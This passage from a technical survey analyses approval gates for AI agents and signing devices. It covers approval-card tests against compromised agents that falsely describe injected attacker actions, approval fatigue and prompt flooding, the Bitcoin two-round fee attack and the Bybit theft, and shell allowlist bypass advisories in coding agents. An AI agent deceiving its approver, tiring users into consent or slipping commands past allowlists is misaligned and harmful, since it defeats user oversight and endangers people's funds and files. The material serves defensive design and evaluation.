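The cards must also be *injective*: two different effects must never produce the same card. Otherwise, even a perfect reader may approve the wrong effect. Kodathala and colleagues found this fault in a prompt feature of the Model Context Protocol, which passes on whatever message the tool's server writes. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both ran after the user accepted. ASU has an automated test that checks that different digests give different cards.

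A hurried reader may not notice that two cards differ, for example if only one digit of an account number has changed. ASU's title line and its warnings about new recipients are meant for such cases. A gate with saved payees can also show the name under which the user saved the account.

### What the card changed in tests

Kodathala and colleagues compared nine approval designs by running them all through the same gateway. No human subjects took part. Programs acted as the approver in most tests, using error rates the researchers had assumed, and language models did so in one experiment.

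In 27,108 scripted trials, a fully compromised agent tried one technique at a time. Tying the approval to the digest stopped all the attacks made after the user approved. When the user approved only a session, the agent could always swap the arguments, reuse an old approval, redirect a symbolic link, or extend a standing permission to a new recipient. None of these attacks worked against ASU.

The digest cannot help if the approver misunderstood the effect. To test the card itself, Kodathala and colleagues used 609 pairs of AgentDojo tasks, each combining a user's task with an attacker's. They replayed the benchmark's tool calls while the agent falsely described the attacker's action as the one the user wanted. The results therefore measure the approval step, not how susceptible a model is to injection. The table shows how often the harmful effect ran.

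| What the approver sees | Approver who compares the effect with the task | Approver who trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| ASU's card, including the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| ASU's card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |

The 3 per cent is a best case, because the simulated approver compared the whole card with the one the user's task should have produced, which is more than any person would do. The policy allowed all the effects that still ran, such as fetching a web page, without approval. In the scripted trials, a simulated approver that overlooked some differences let a false description through 10 per cent of the time with ASU's card and every time with the agent's text.

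The card did not protect an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. Removing the explanation cut harmful effects for this approver from 54 to 5 per cent. The card's benefit therefore depends on people reading the right part of it, and these tests could not measure whether they do.

Dynamic linking requires showing the payee and amount. When the agent described its actions honestly, the simulated approver that overlooks some differences let through 20 per cent of attacks when shown only those two details and 6 per cent when shown the full card. The shorter display left out the text of an injected email and any extra recipients.

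Fifteen language models from nine vendors then acted as approvers. They judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests, first from the agent's description and then from ASU's card. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the request when shown the agent's description, which omitted the copy, and refused it when shown the card, which listed both recipients. Overall, the models refused 30 per cent of harmful requests from the description and 98 per cent from the card. Every model improved, and the lowest score with the card was 90 per cent.

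The models never refused a harmless request when they saw only the description, but they refused 16 per cent when they saw the card. Kodathala and colleagues had used placeholder text in the tests instead of real messages and files, and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model objected to sending a placeholder instead of the requested content. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The placeholders affected the results for harmful requests much less. The models would have caught 92 per cent of these even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

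The models did equally well with or without the agent's explanation on the card, but leaving it out made a large difference for the approver who trusted the agent. Leaving it out therefore seems safer until someone has tested the card on people. But the card must still show some text that the agent wrote, such as the body of an email, and an attacker can use that text to address the approver. Only three of the harmful requests tried to pressure or reassure the approver, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well models resist this.

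Asking for approval on a second device added no measurable benefit. Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own machine, without a passkey. It matched ASU in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed only because this version offered no standing permissions. No test let the attacker take over the machine's display, which is when a phone should help. The phone also provides a signed receipt that other people can check. Both are good reasons to use a phone for large payments, but they are supported by argument and proof, not by the measured attack rates.

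### Standing permissions

People tire of approving the same thing repeatedly, so most systems offer a *standing permission*, which approves similar effects in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentions the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex, which let users approve an action once, for a whole session, or for longer. Deciding which effects count as similar is difficult.

Users often choose very broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions let the agent run anything through an interpreter such as Python, and so, in practice, almost any command.

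ASU makes its standing permissions much narrower. After the user ticks "allow similar" on a card, the gateway, not the agent, builds the permission from the approved descriptor. Every argument keeps its approved value, except that an amount may vary up to a limit and free text may vary up to a certain length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. The permission applies to one tool in one session, expires, and limits the number of uses and the total amount. The phone signs a challenge that includes the permission's digest, so nobody can widen the permission afterwards. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), another design for AI agents, also has a person sign permissions of limited scope.

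Narrow standing permissions save fewer questions than broad ones. In an experiment on how often to ask, they made no difference, because no user task in AgentDojo repeats a similar effect. They can also magnify a mistake. In trials where an agent tried to reach a new recipient, a simulated approver that often approved without reading let the attack through 30 per cent of the time without standing permissions and 70 per cent of the time with them, because one careless approval also covered later messages.

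*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that broader rules written in advance may also work less well than hoped. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action. Another first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group with rules blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 per cent for the group that judged every action.

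Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules decided little on their own. When asked, people with rules approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group without rules. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything dangerous. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. Some of these approvals were probably sincere, because the actions were unrequested extras, such as a phone call to confirm a flight, rather than attacks. The groups are also not perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some participants later and assigned all of them to the group with rules.

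If the gate requires approval only for payments above 100 dollars, a compromised agent can avoid it by sending a large sum in small parts. ASU therefore also counts effects over time. By default, a user's agents may carry out five effects or spend 200 dollars within ten minutes, not counting effects that only read data. After that, the user must give a fresh approval, even if a standing permission covers the effect. In the scripted trials, splitting a payment always succeeded without this rule and never with it. An attacker who waits can still stay below the limit, so a gate for payments also needs a daily or monthly total.

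### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines *approval fatigue* as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97 per cent of permission prompts. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue.

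Anthropic also tested attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. It replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The prompt showed the command itself, not a false description, so most testers missed the danger despite an accurate display. Anthropic used the results to promote an automatic reviewer that it sells with the product, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own files. Still, so many testers missed the command that more care would probably not bring the share close to zero.

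A user who is shown a command may not see what effect it will have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. If the gate could work out which files were about to change, a card listing them would be more useful to a tired user.

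A compromised agent can deliberately tire the approver by sending one request after another. ASU allows one open request per session and three per user, merges repeated requests, accepts six calls a minute, and locks out an agent after three refusals. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure whether seven agent runtimes limit such floods within a run, and none does. Without ASU's limits, flooding always succeeded against a simulated approver that sometimes overlooks differences. The limits reduced the success rate to between 45 and 60 per cent, but not to zero, because each remaining request gave the approver another chance to make a mistake.

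Reducing the number of prompts helps only if the gate keeps the right ones. In a simulation where each prompt made the next approval more likely, attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the gate prompted the user about everything and 62 per cent when it prompted about nothing. Prompting only about amounts and new payees gave 31 per cent, but in most of those successful attacks the gate had allowed the harmful effect without a prompt. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of user fatigue, so the exact figures matter little.

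A model can take over much of the reviewing, since it does not tire. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the commands in a set where the testers caught 13.6 per cent. But after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so a persistent agent can still reach a tired person. In Yan's study, a third group saw only the actions that a model had declined to allow. The model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. For effects that nobody should approve in a hurry, such as a payment to a new account, the gate can refuse until the user has added the payee in a separate step.

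## Signing transactions

A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. Software on a computer or phone, the *host*, prepares each payment and sends it to the device, which shows the payment on its own screen and signs it when the owner presses a button. Homoliak and Perešíni (2024) point out in *SoK* that one model, the Ledger Nano, had no screen, so its owner could not check what it was signing. Malware on the host cannot read the keys, but it can prepare any payment. The safety of the owner's money therefore depends on how well the device can work out what a payment does.

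### A Bitcoin payment with numbers

A Bitcoin wallet owns separate coins of different sizes, each created by an earlier transaction, rather than an account balance. A payment spends whole coins and creates new ones. Suppose the owner has coins of 0.60 and 0.50 bitcoin and wants to pay someone 0.30. The host decides to spend both coins and returns what is left to the owner as change.

| Part of the payment | Bitcoin | How the device knows |
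|---|---|---|
| Coin A (input) | 0.60 | The host supplies the amount |
| Coin B (input) | 0.50 | The host supplies the amount |
| Payment (output) | 0.30 | The transaction states it, and the owner checks it |
| Change (output) | 0.7999 | The transaction states it, and the device checks that the address is its own |
| Fee | 0.0001 | The device calculates it |

No field in the transaction holds the fee. It is whatever the outputs leave over:

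```text
fee = (0.60 + 0.50) − (0.30 + 0.7999) = 0.0001
```

The device can check the change without the owner's help. The host specifies which of the wallet's keys the change address belongs to, and the device derives that key's address from its master key and compares it with the one in the transaction. If the host had substituted an attacker's address, the two would not match, and the device would show the 0.7999 as a second payment. This check is easy to get wrong. Trezor, a hardware-wallet maker, includes a March 2020 flaw called "Malicious change in mixed transactions" in its *Past security issues*.

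The input amounts are harder to check. A transaction identifies each coin it spends by the digest of the transaction that created the coin and a position within that transaction, but it leaves out the amount. Ledger's *Segregated Witness and Hardware Wallets* warns that an attacker can therefore lie about an amount to inflate the fee. For example, the host could report that coin A holds 0.20 and reduce the change to 0.3999. The device would add 0.20 and 0.50, subtract the outputs and show a fee of 0.0001, when the real fee would be 0.4001.

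Under Bitcoin's original rules, a signature does not cover the input amounts, so the network would accept this payment. The device can protect itself by asking for the whole transaction that created each coin. It computes that transaction's digest, checks that it matches the one in the input, and then reads the true amount. According to Bitcoin Optech (2020), a technical newsletter, one such transaction can be almost a megabyte and a payment can refer to thousands of them, so a small device may have to process gigabytes.

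### What each signature covers

A Bitcoin transaction carries a separate signature for each coin it spends. As part of an upgrade called segregated witness, *BIP 143* (Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 143; Lau and Wuille, 2016) made each signature also cover the amount of its own coin. If the host gives an offline signing device a false amount, the device signs a digest that the network will not reproduce, so the signature is invalid. Lau and Wuille concluded that such a device could safely learn the amounts from an untrusted source.

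That was true of a single signature but not of a payment with two. An attacker who controls the host can proceed as follows:

1. The host sends the payment with the reduced change of 0.3999. It gives a false 0.20 for coin A and the true 0.50 for coin B. The screen shows 0.30 to the payee and a fee of 0.0001, and the owner approves.
2. The device returns two signatures. The one for coin A is invalid and the one for coin B is valid.
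3. The host reports a minor fault and asks the owner to sign again. This time it gives the true 0.60 for coin A and a false 0.10 for coin B. The total is 0.70 again, so the screen looks the same.
4. The device returns a valid signature for coin A and an invalid one for coin B.
5. The host combines the two valid signatures. The network accepts the payment, with its fee of 0.4001.

With these two coins the attack can waste at most about 0.50, because in the second round the device has the true size of coin A. A wallet with many small coins is more exposed. Bitcoin Optech describes a worst case in which the owner signs once per coin and loses everything except the payment itself to fees.

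Greg Sanders described the attack in 2017. Saleem Rashid rediscovered it and reported it to Trezor in March 2020. Trezor rated it as high severity and classed the impact as destruction of funds, because the money goes to whoever adds the transaction to the blockchain, usually not the attacker. Trezor fixed the problem by requiring the earlier transactions for the newer coins too, which stopped several wallet programs from working with its devices until their developers updated them. Ledger only displayed a warning when those transactions were missing.

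Bitcoin Optech saw some merit in the milder response, because someone who controls the host would probably prefer to replace the payee's address and collect the money. The same two signing rounds can also make the owner pay twice, if the host prepares two payments that look identical on the screen but spend different coins. Checking the input amounts does not prevent this. The bank in the earlier rent example could refuse a second order with the same payment number, but most hardware wallets keep no record of what they have signed, so they cannot compare a new payment with an earlier one.

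*BIP 341* (Wuille, Nick and Towns, 2020) provided a lasting fix for the fee problem. It specifies the Taproot upgrade, which has since taken effect. Under Taproot, the usual kind of signature covers the amounts of all the coins that the transaction spends. A false amount for coin A therefore also invalidates the signature for coin B, so the host never obtains a valid signature to keep. The table compares the three sets of rules for this kind of signature. Some special kinds cover less.

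| What the signature for coin B covers | Original rules | BIP 143 | BIP 341 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which coins the transaction spends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of coin B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of coin A | No | No | Yes |
| Signing rounds an attacker needs to hide a high fee from a device that trusts the host's amounts | One | Two | Impossible |

BIP 341 signatures also cover the spending conditions of every coin spent in a transaction, which helps a device tell which coins are its own when several people contribute coins.

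The device's arithmetic was correct throughout. The owner approved the payment as a whole, with a fee that depended on both amounts, but neither signature covered both amounts. The digest in Agent Step-Up, the approval gateway described earlier, avoids this problem by covering every value on the approval card.

### Partially signed transactions

The host needs a way to send the device all this supporting evidence. *BIP 0174* (Chow, 2017) defined a standard format for it, the *partially signed Bitcoin transaction* (PSBT), which carries everything an offline signer needs. According to *Partially-signed bitcoin transactions (bip174)*, diyhpl.us' record of a 2018 talk, the format contains the raw unsigned transaction and a set of labelled fields for each input. One field can hold the complete earlier transaction. In *Unified partial signature format*, part of the discussion that preceded PSBT,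 the Bitcoin developer sipa (2017) explained that without this field the creator of a transaction could lie about an amount and have the signer give away a fortune in fees. Another field holds the evidence that an output is the signer's own change, according to the tutorial *psbt explained*.

The signer must verify this evidence, because without checks the extra fields are just more claims from the host. *Additional tests for BIP 174* (achow101, 2018) proposes text for the specification that lists the conditions to check, starting with whether the digest of the supplied earlier transaction matches the one in the input.

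PSBT is a format for inspection, because the host chooses the coins, the outputs and the fee, and the device accepts or refuses them. It is still much safer than handing a gate an arbitrary string of SQL, because the transaction has a fixed structure and the device computes the digest itself. If the device computes the digest from the values it has parsed and displayed, rather than from the host's bytes, a misreading produces a digest that the network does not recognise, and the payment fails. A device that works this way satisfies the second condition of construction, that only bytes written by the trusted side take effect.

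A device that built the whole transaction itself would take only a payee and an amount, then choose the coins, the change address and the fee by its own rules. It would need an up-to-date list of its coins, which most hardware wallets do not keep, and a trusted record of payees to avoid relying on the host for the payee's address.

### Contract calls and the Bybit theft

On Ethereum and similar networks, a transaction can call a *smart contract*, a program stored on the network. It specifies the contract's address, an amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency) and a string of data. To send 25 USDC, a token worth about a dollar each, the data looks like this, with the payee's address shortened:

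```text
a9059cbb              the function transfer(address,uint256)
0000...5f3c9a         the payee's address
0000...017d7840       25,000,000 millionths of a USDC
```

The first four bytes of the data in an Ethereum contract call come from a digest of the function's name and parameter types. What the function does depends on the contract's code, which is not part of the transaction, so a signing device that has no description of the contract can show little more than an address and a row of digits. Approving these without knowing what they mean is called *blind signing*. A Bitcoin device can work out a transaction's whole effect from the transaction itself and a few earlier ones.

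On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including roughly 401,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a multisignature wallet made by the company Safe. Such a wallet is a contract that acts only when enough of its owners sign the same message. Bybit's staff used Safe's website to prepare a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, and approved it on hardware devices.

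Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that investigated the theft for Bybit, found that the attackers had replaced a script on Safe's website two days before it. Safe said the attackers got in through a developer's compromised machine. The script targeted Bybit's wallet. When staff prepared their transfer, it left the expected details on the website's screen but sent a different message to the signing devices. About two minutes after the theft, the attackers replaced the script with a clean version. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case as an interface that displayed one transaction while the signers signed another.

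| Field of the message | Ordinary transfer of ether | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The exchange's other wallet | The attackers' contract |
| Ether sent | The amount of the transfer | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A call to a function named `transfer` |
| Operation | Ordinary call | Delegated call |

A *delegated call* runs another contract's code as though it were the wallet's own. The attackers' function had the same name and parameters as the standard one for moving tokens, but its code overwrote the record of which program the wallet should run. The wallet then ran the attackers' program, which let them empty it without further signatures. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last person to sign, later said he had not fully checked what his device displayed. If the device had decoded only the function's name, it would have shown him "transfer".

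If Bybit had instead used its own trusted component to build these transfers, a request would have named the source wallet, one saved destination and an amount. The component would have copied the destination's address from its own records, left the data empty and always used an ordinary call. The request would have had no field for the operation, so nobody could have requested a delegated call. Each signing device would have signed only the component's message and rejected the one from the website. In the actual theft, the only safeguard against a false message was whether the signers noticed something wrong.

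Building the message from a typed request would have worked only if the attackers could not reach the component that built it. Letting Safe's website do this would have changed nothing, because the attackers controlled the website. The wallet contract would also still have accepted delegated calls, so enough keys would have had to be behind such a component that the rest could not authorise a transaction on their own.

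### Typed data and clear signing

Besides transactions, Ethereum wallets sign messages that a contract checks later. The oldest method, `eth_sign`, signs any bytes at all, and developers have abandoned it as too dangerous. EIP-712, a standard from 2017, gives a message named fields with types, and the wallet signs this digest:

```text
digest = keccak256(0x19 0x01 || domain_separator || message_hash)
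```

Keccak256 is Ethereum's hash function, and `||` joins pieces of data. The message hash covers the fields and their type definitions. The domain separator is the hash of a short record that normally identifies the application, the network and the contract that will check the signature. It prevents someone from using a signature meant for one contract with another.

Typed fields let a wallet show more than a row of digits, but users may still not understand them. The message that Bybit's staff signed was EIP-712 typed data. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, report that wallets usually display such messages as raw JSON, which overwhelms most users. Of the 50 people they asked, mostly experienced users, 78 per cent said they check the amount before signing and 71 per cent said they check the recipient, but few said they look at the network or the expiry time.

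In a second test, 30 people saw simulated signing screens. Forty per cent agreed to let an application spend an unlimited amount of their money, although on average they rated this request as the riskiest of the eight. Participants signed a request from a suspicious contract as often as an ordinary spending request, 43.3 per cent of the time, so they evidently could not tell the two apart. No real money was at stake, and people might be more careful with their own wallets.

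ERC-7730, a format proposed in 2024, aims to improve these displays. The developer of a contract, or someone else who knows it well, writes a file that explains how to show each function. A simplified description of the USDC transfer above would be:

```json
{
  "transfer(address to,uint256 value)": {
    "intent": "Send",
    "fields": [
      {"path": "to", "label": "To", "format": "addressName"},
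      {"path": "value", "label": "Amount", "format": "tokenAmount"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The complete file also specifies the contract and network it applies to. A device can use the file to display "Send 25 USDC" and the payee instead of the raw data, which is known as *clear signing*. You et al. still list ERC-7730 as a draft in November 2026. Even a wallet that supports ERC-7730 must show raw data for any contract that lacks a description.

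Clear signing probably helps people. In a study with 128 participants, Qin and Duan compared an ordinary wallet screen with a prototype that translates requests into plain language and marks the risks. People who used the prototype were better at identifying risky requests and found the task less demanding. A good description of Safe's messages might also have warned Bybit's staff by showing a delegated call to an unfamiliar contract.

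But clear signing still inspects bytes that the proposer wrote. The device interprets them using a description, and the contract interprets them again when it runs. If the description is wrong or the contract's code changes, the screen and the effect can differ, much as CouchDB's two parsers did. The device also has to trust whoever wrote and distributed the description. A constructing wallet could instead use the same knowledge of the contract to write the call data from a payee and an amount.

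### Signing a plan instead of a finished transaction

Penumbra, a private blockchain, shows that a signing device can do something close to this even when it cannot build the whole transaction. Its finished transactions hide their contents, so a device that inspected one would find nothing to display. Penumbra's *Transaction Signing* describes a different procedure. The user reviews a `TransactionPlan`, which lists every action, the fee and the network in readable form. Two components then work from the same plan:

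1. The signer computes a digest of the transaction's effects, the *effect hash*, directly from the plan and signs it.
2. A separate builder, which does not have the signing key, constructs the transaction and generates the mathematical proofs that it is valid. This takes a lot of computation, so it would be a poor task for a small device.
3. The builder leaves placeholders for the signatures and replaces them with the real ones when they are ready.

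The procedure depends on separating two kinds of data. *Effecting data* determines what the transaction does, such as which coins it spends and creates. *Authorising data*, such as proofs and signatures, only allows the transaction to happen. The effect hash covers all the effecting data. For one action, it is:

```text
effect_hash = BLAKE2b-512(len(type_url) || type_url || encoded_action)
```

BLAKE2b-512 is a digest function, and `type_url` is a text label for the kind of action. The length at the front marks where the label ends. The hash of the whole transaction combines the hashes of all the actions, the number of actions, and the hashes of the fee and other shared fields.

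If the builder changes the payee or the amount, the effect hash changes and the signature no longer matches, so the network rejects the transaction. The signer therefore controls the effect even though another program writes the final bytes. The signer never receives those bytes, so it does not need a second parser to compare them with the plan. Bitcoin devices also compute their own digests, but they can compute them from the transaction itself because its contents are public.

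The plan may still come from a hostile program. Penumbra ensures that the transaction matches the plan, but a plan to pay an attacker is valid too, so the user has to notice the wrong address. To remove that risk, the trusted side would have to take the payee from a saved record, as the gate for rent payments does.

### Wallets for AI agents

An AI agent that trades or pays for services may need transactions signed when nobody is available to approve them. Companies now sell wallets for this, some of which inspect transactions while others build them.

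Turnkey's *End-User Delegated Agent Signing*, a guide from one such company, describes a design that inspects transactions. The key stays in a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a processor. The agent submits a complete transaction, and a policy engine in the enclave decides whether to sign it. The agent has no permissions until the user writes rules for it, and the user can also require a person to approve certain transactions.

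One of Turnkey's sample rules lets an agent call one function of Uniswap, a token exchange service, on Ethereum's main network. The rule checks only the address, the network and the first four bytes of the data. The rest of the data holds the function's arguments, including the amount to exchange, the minimum the agent will accept in return and the address that receives the proceeds. A hijacked agent could therefore exchange the wallet's tokens and send the proceeds to an attacker without breaking the rule. Turnkey also lets users upload a description of a contract and write rules about its arguments. Such a rule could fix the receiving address, but its author has to know every argument that matters.

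Clique's *Parameter-Based Transaction Building* describes a service that takes a recipient, an amount, a token and the token's number of decimal places from a caller who wants to make a transfer. The service sets the network fees, writes the transaction and signs it in protected hardware, so it is a constructing gate for simple transfers. For other contract calls, the caller provides "transaction data" along with the function's parameters. If the service copies that data into the transaction, the caller is writing part of what the contract executes.

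It is also questionable to ask the agent for the number of decimal places. USDC has six, while many tokens have eighteen. An agent that gave eighteen for USDC would turn a payment of 25 into 25 trillion. The payment would presumably fail for lack of funds, but the service could avoid the problem by looking the number up in a trusted record. Neither company's guide reports testing its wallet against a hijacked agent.

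### What agent payment protocols ask a wallet to sign

Several protocols now let agents pay merchants. Google's AP2 uses a signed *mandate* to record what the user has approved, such as "pay this coffee shop at most 25 dollars by Friday". With x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website answers a request with its price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment. In both cases, someone has to translate the purchase into an object that a token contract accepts. A study by You and colleagues examined what can go wrong in that translation.

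Their main example is the *permit*, a signed message that gives someone an *allowance*, the right to take tokens from the signer's account. Suppose the permit names the coffee shop, 25 USDC and a deadline of Friday. Every field matches the mandate, but the deadline only limits when someone can submit the permit. Once submitted, the allowance lasts until the shop uses it or the user revokes it, and the shop can send the money to any address. Someone who steals the shop's key a month later can take the 25 USDC. You et al. suggest that an accurate signing screen would show "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

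The protocols and their sample code can request several kinds of object from a wallet, and not all of them have this fault. The table compares them with an ordinary permit and two related allowances. Permit2 is a shared contract that accepts users' signatures as authorisation to move tokens.

| Object the wallet signs | Who can receive the money | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-3009 transfer, used by AP2's sample code and x402 | The signed address | Within the signed times |
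| x402 payment through Permit2 | The signed address, enforced by x402's settlement contract | Until the signed deadline |
| ERC-7710 delegation, accepted by x402 | Depends on its restrictions | Depends on its restrictions |
| Permit or approval naming the shop | Anyone the shop chooses | Until used up or revoked |
| Permit2 allowance naming the shop | Anyone the shop chooses | Until it expires |

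Some versions of x402 also request a permit or an unlimited approval that names Permit2 itself. This gives the merchant no direct access to the user's tokens, because Permit2 moves them only with a further signature from the user.

You and colleagues define safety by everything that an object makes possible. A mandate M specifies a network, a token, a set of payees Y, a maximum total κ and a period from t₀ to t₁. Let Auth(σ) be every sequence of transfers that an attacker could cause with the signed object σ, and Allowed(M) every sequence that the mandate permits. The object respects the mandate if:

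```text
Auth(σ) ⊆ Allowed(M)
```

They prove that, for a mandate with fixed payees, a maximum and an expiry, an object can meet this condition only if it fixes the recipients, limits the total and restricts when the money can move. Ordinary permits and approvals cannot meet the condition, whatever their fields contain.

Delegations need care. If a delegation fixes the recipient of a transfer but also allows the `approve` function, the recipient can obtain an allowance and send the money elsewhere. A limit of 10 dollars a day permits 70 dollars over a week, which may surprise someone who approved a single purchase of 10 dollars.

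To test various checks, You et al. generated 2,130 objects and ran attack programs against real contract code on a local copy of the network. In 1,680 cases, an attack moved money in a way the mandate did not allow. The table shows how many of these cases each check accepted.

| Check | Harmful objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Displayed payee, amount, token and network match the mandate | 570 |
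| The same, and the displayed expiry is early enough | 295 |
| Every address is on an approved list, the details match and no allowance is unlimited | 646 |
| Closure, You and colleagues' own checker | 0 |

The check that simulates the intended payment accepted 840 objects. Of the harmful objects, 265 passed both the second and third checks in the table. Ninety of these were allowances and similar objects that let the payee choose where the money went. Others would have allowed a payment too early, or authorised the same payment twice after a retry. In one trial, the attack used a permit whose displayed details were all correct to take 285.09 USDC 30 days after the mandate had expired.

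The check built into x402 was also weak because the service that verifies a payment compares it with requirements that the merchant supplies. The service accepted 120 of the 780 harmful objects it could judge when these requirements matched the user's mandate, and 690 when a dishonest merchant wrote them.

Closure works out which recipients, amounts and times an object allows under the code of the contract that will use it, and refuses anything it does not recognise. It accepted all 450 harmless objects and checked each in millionths of a second. You et al. wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, so a perfect score is partly expected. An independent program that composed its own attacks found no way to misuse any object that Closure had accepted, though it missed 7 of the 56 harmful objects in its sample. Because the objects were generated, the results don't show how often real agents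 or merchants produce harmful ones.

Closure is a very good inspecting gate, but it has to interpret 13 kinds of object and keep a list of trusted contracts. A wallet that builds its own payments needs much less. Given a mandate, it could write an ERC-3009 transfer with the shop's address, the amount and the allowed times. It would never sign permits, so it would not have to check them. It would support fewer shops, because it could not pay those that accept only other kinds of object.

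Both kinds of wallet need the coffee shop's correct payment address. AP2's mandates identify the merchant and an amount in ordinary currency, and its sample code takes the receiving address from the payment requirements. You et al. recommend that, when the user approves the mandate, the wallet look up the shop's address, the token and its number of decimal places in trusted records. This would prevent an agent, or a merchant impersonating the shop, from supplying the address.

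## Agent tools that run commands, code and file operations

Many agents have a tool that passes a single string to a *shell*, the program that interprets typed commands. That string can cause almost any effect on the machine, and the shell rewrites it before it starts a program. Suppose an agent sends this line to Bash, the usual shell on Linux:

```bash
cat "$HOME"/notes/*.txt | grep $(date +%Y) > found.txt
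```

Bash handles it roughly like this:

1. It divides the line into words and operators. The `|` connects two commands, and the `>` sends the output to a file.
2. It replaces `$HOME` with the current value of that variable.
3. It runs `date +%Y` and inserts the output, here the year.
4. It splits unquoted results into separate words, at spaces or at whatever characters the variable `IFS` contains.
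5. It replaces `*.txt` with the names of the files that match.
6. It removes the quotation marks, creates or empties `found.txt`, and starts `cat` and `grep`.

A common kind of gate compares the start of the string with a list of permitted commands. The list would probably include `cat`, because it only prints files, and the gate would then approve this line, which runs three programs and overwrites a file. To judge the line correctly, the gate must predict all six steps. Even a perfect shell parser would not be enough, because the final words also depend on variables, the contents of a folder and another program's output.

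### Allowlists that failed

Anthropic has repeatedly repaired the checks in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), a copy of an August 2025 advisory, describes a parsing error involving `echo` that could let an attacker run an untrusted command without the user's confirmation. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) describes a similar error with the search program `rg`, from September 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) describes another with `find`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), mistakes in handling the shell variable `IFS` and short command options made it possible to bypass the check for read-only commands.

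GitHub's Copilot CLI had a similar check. *CVE-2026-29783* (2026), an entry in the database of the Spanish government agency INCIBE, explains that Bash can transform a variable's value while inserting it, and that an attacker could hide a command in that transformation. Copilot CLI classified the whole line as read-only even when it contained such a command.

Other failures did not involve parsing. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) reports that Claude Code's list of safe commands was too broad, so an attacker could read a file and send its contents over the network without a prompt. In the code editor Cursor, some commands built into the shell could run without being on the list of permitted commands. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), an attacker could use them to change variables that influence trusted commands. A gate could then parse a later, permitted command correctly and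 still be wrong about its effect. In `--yolo` mode, Google's Gemini CLI ignored its detailed list of permitted commands, so a setting that permitted only `echo` allowed every command, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*.

The vendors fixed these flaws, and the advisories don't show that anyone used them in a real attack. The record for the Cursor flaw lists no known exploitation as of January 2026. Most of the attacks required getting malicious text to the model, which is easy if the agent reads web pages or other people's code. UT Austin's slides on agent permissions describe using patterns to block certain command strings as a guardrail against accidents.

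### Commands that change before the shell reads them

Even a correct prediction assumes that the shell receives the text the gate checked. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this is false when nobody is attacking. They divide the route from model to program into five *hops*: the encoding of the tool call, the wrapper that starts the shell, the shell's own parsing, the handover to the program, and the program's parsing of its arguments. If *a* is the action that the agent's text denotes, and *rᵢ* is the action that the receiver at hop *i* understands, the call arrives correctly when *rᵢ = a* at every hop. The first faulty hop on a route Π is:

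```text
FD(a, Π) = min { i | rᵢ ≠ a }
```

Because running old commands again would have been dangerous, Yang and colleagues kept each agent's normal way of starting a command but replaced the final program with one that only reports what it received. They then used the receiver's own parser to check whether the original and received text meant the same thing, since two different strings can be the same command.

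The main data were 47,828 shell calls that six developers at one company made on Windows over 11 weeks, using Claude Code and Codex. The researchers focused on *exposed* calls, whose text has features a hop might alter, such as double backslashes or a length of at least 1,000 characters.

| Kind of call | Exposed calls | Changed on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Bash, through Claude Code | 7,491 | 902 (12.0%) |
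| PowerShell, through Claude Code or Codex | 4,491 | 297 (6.6%) |
| All | 11,982 | 1,199 (10.0%) |

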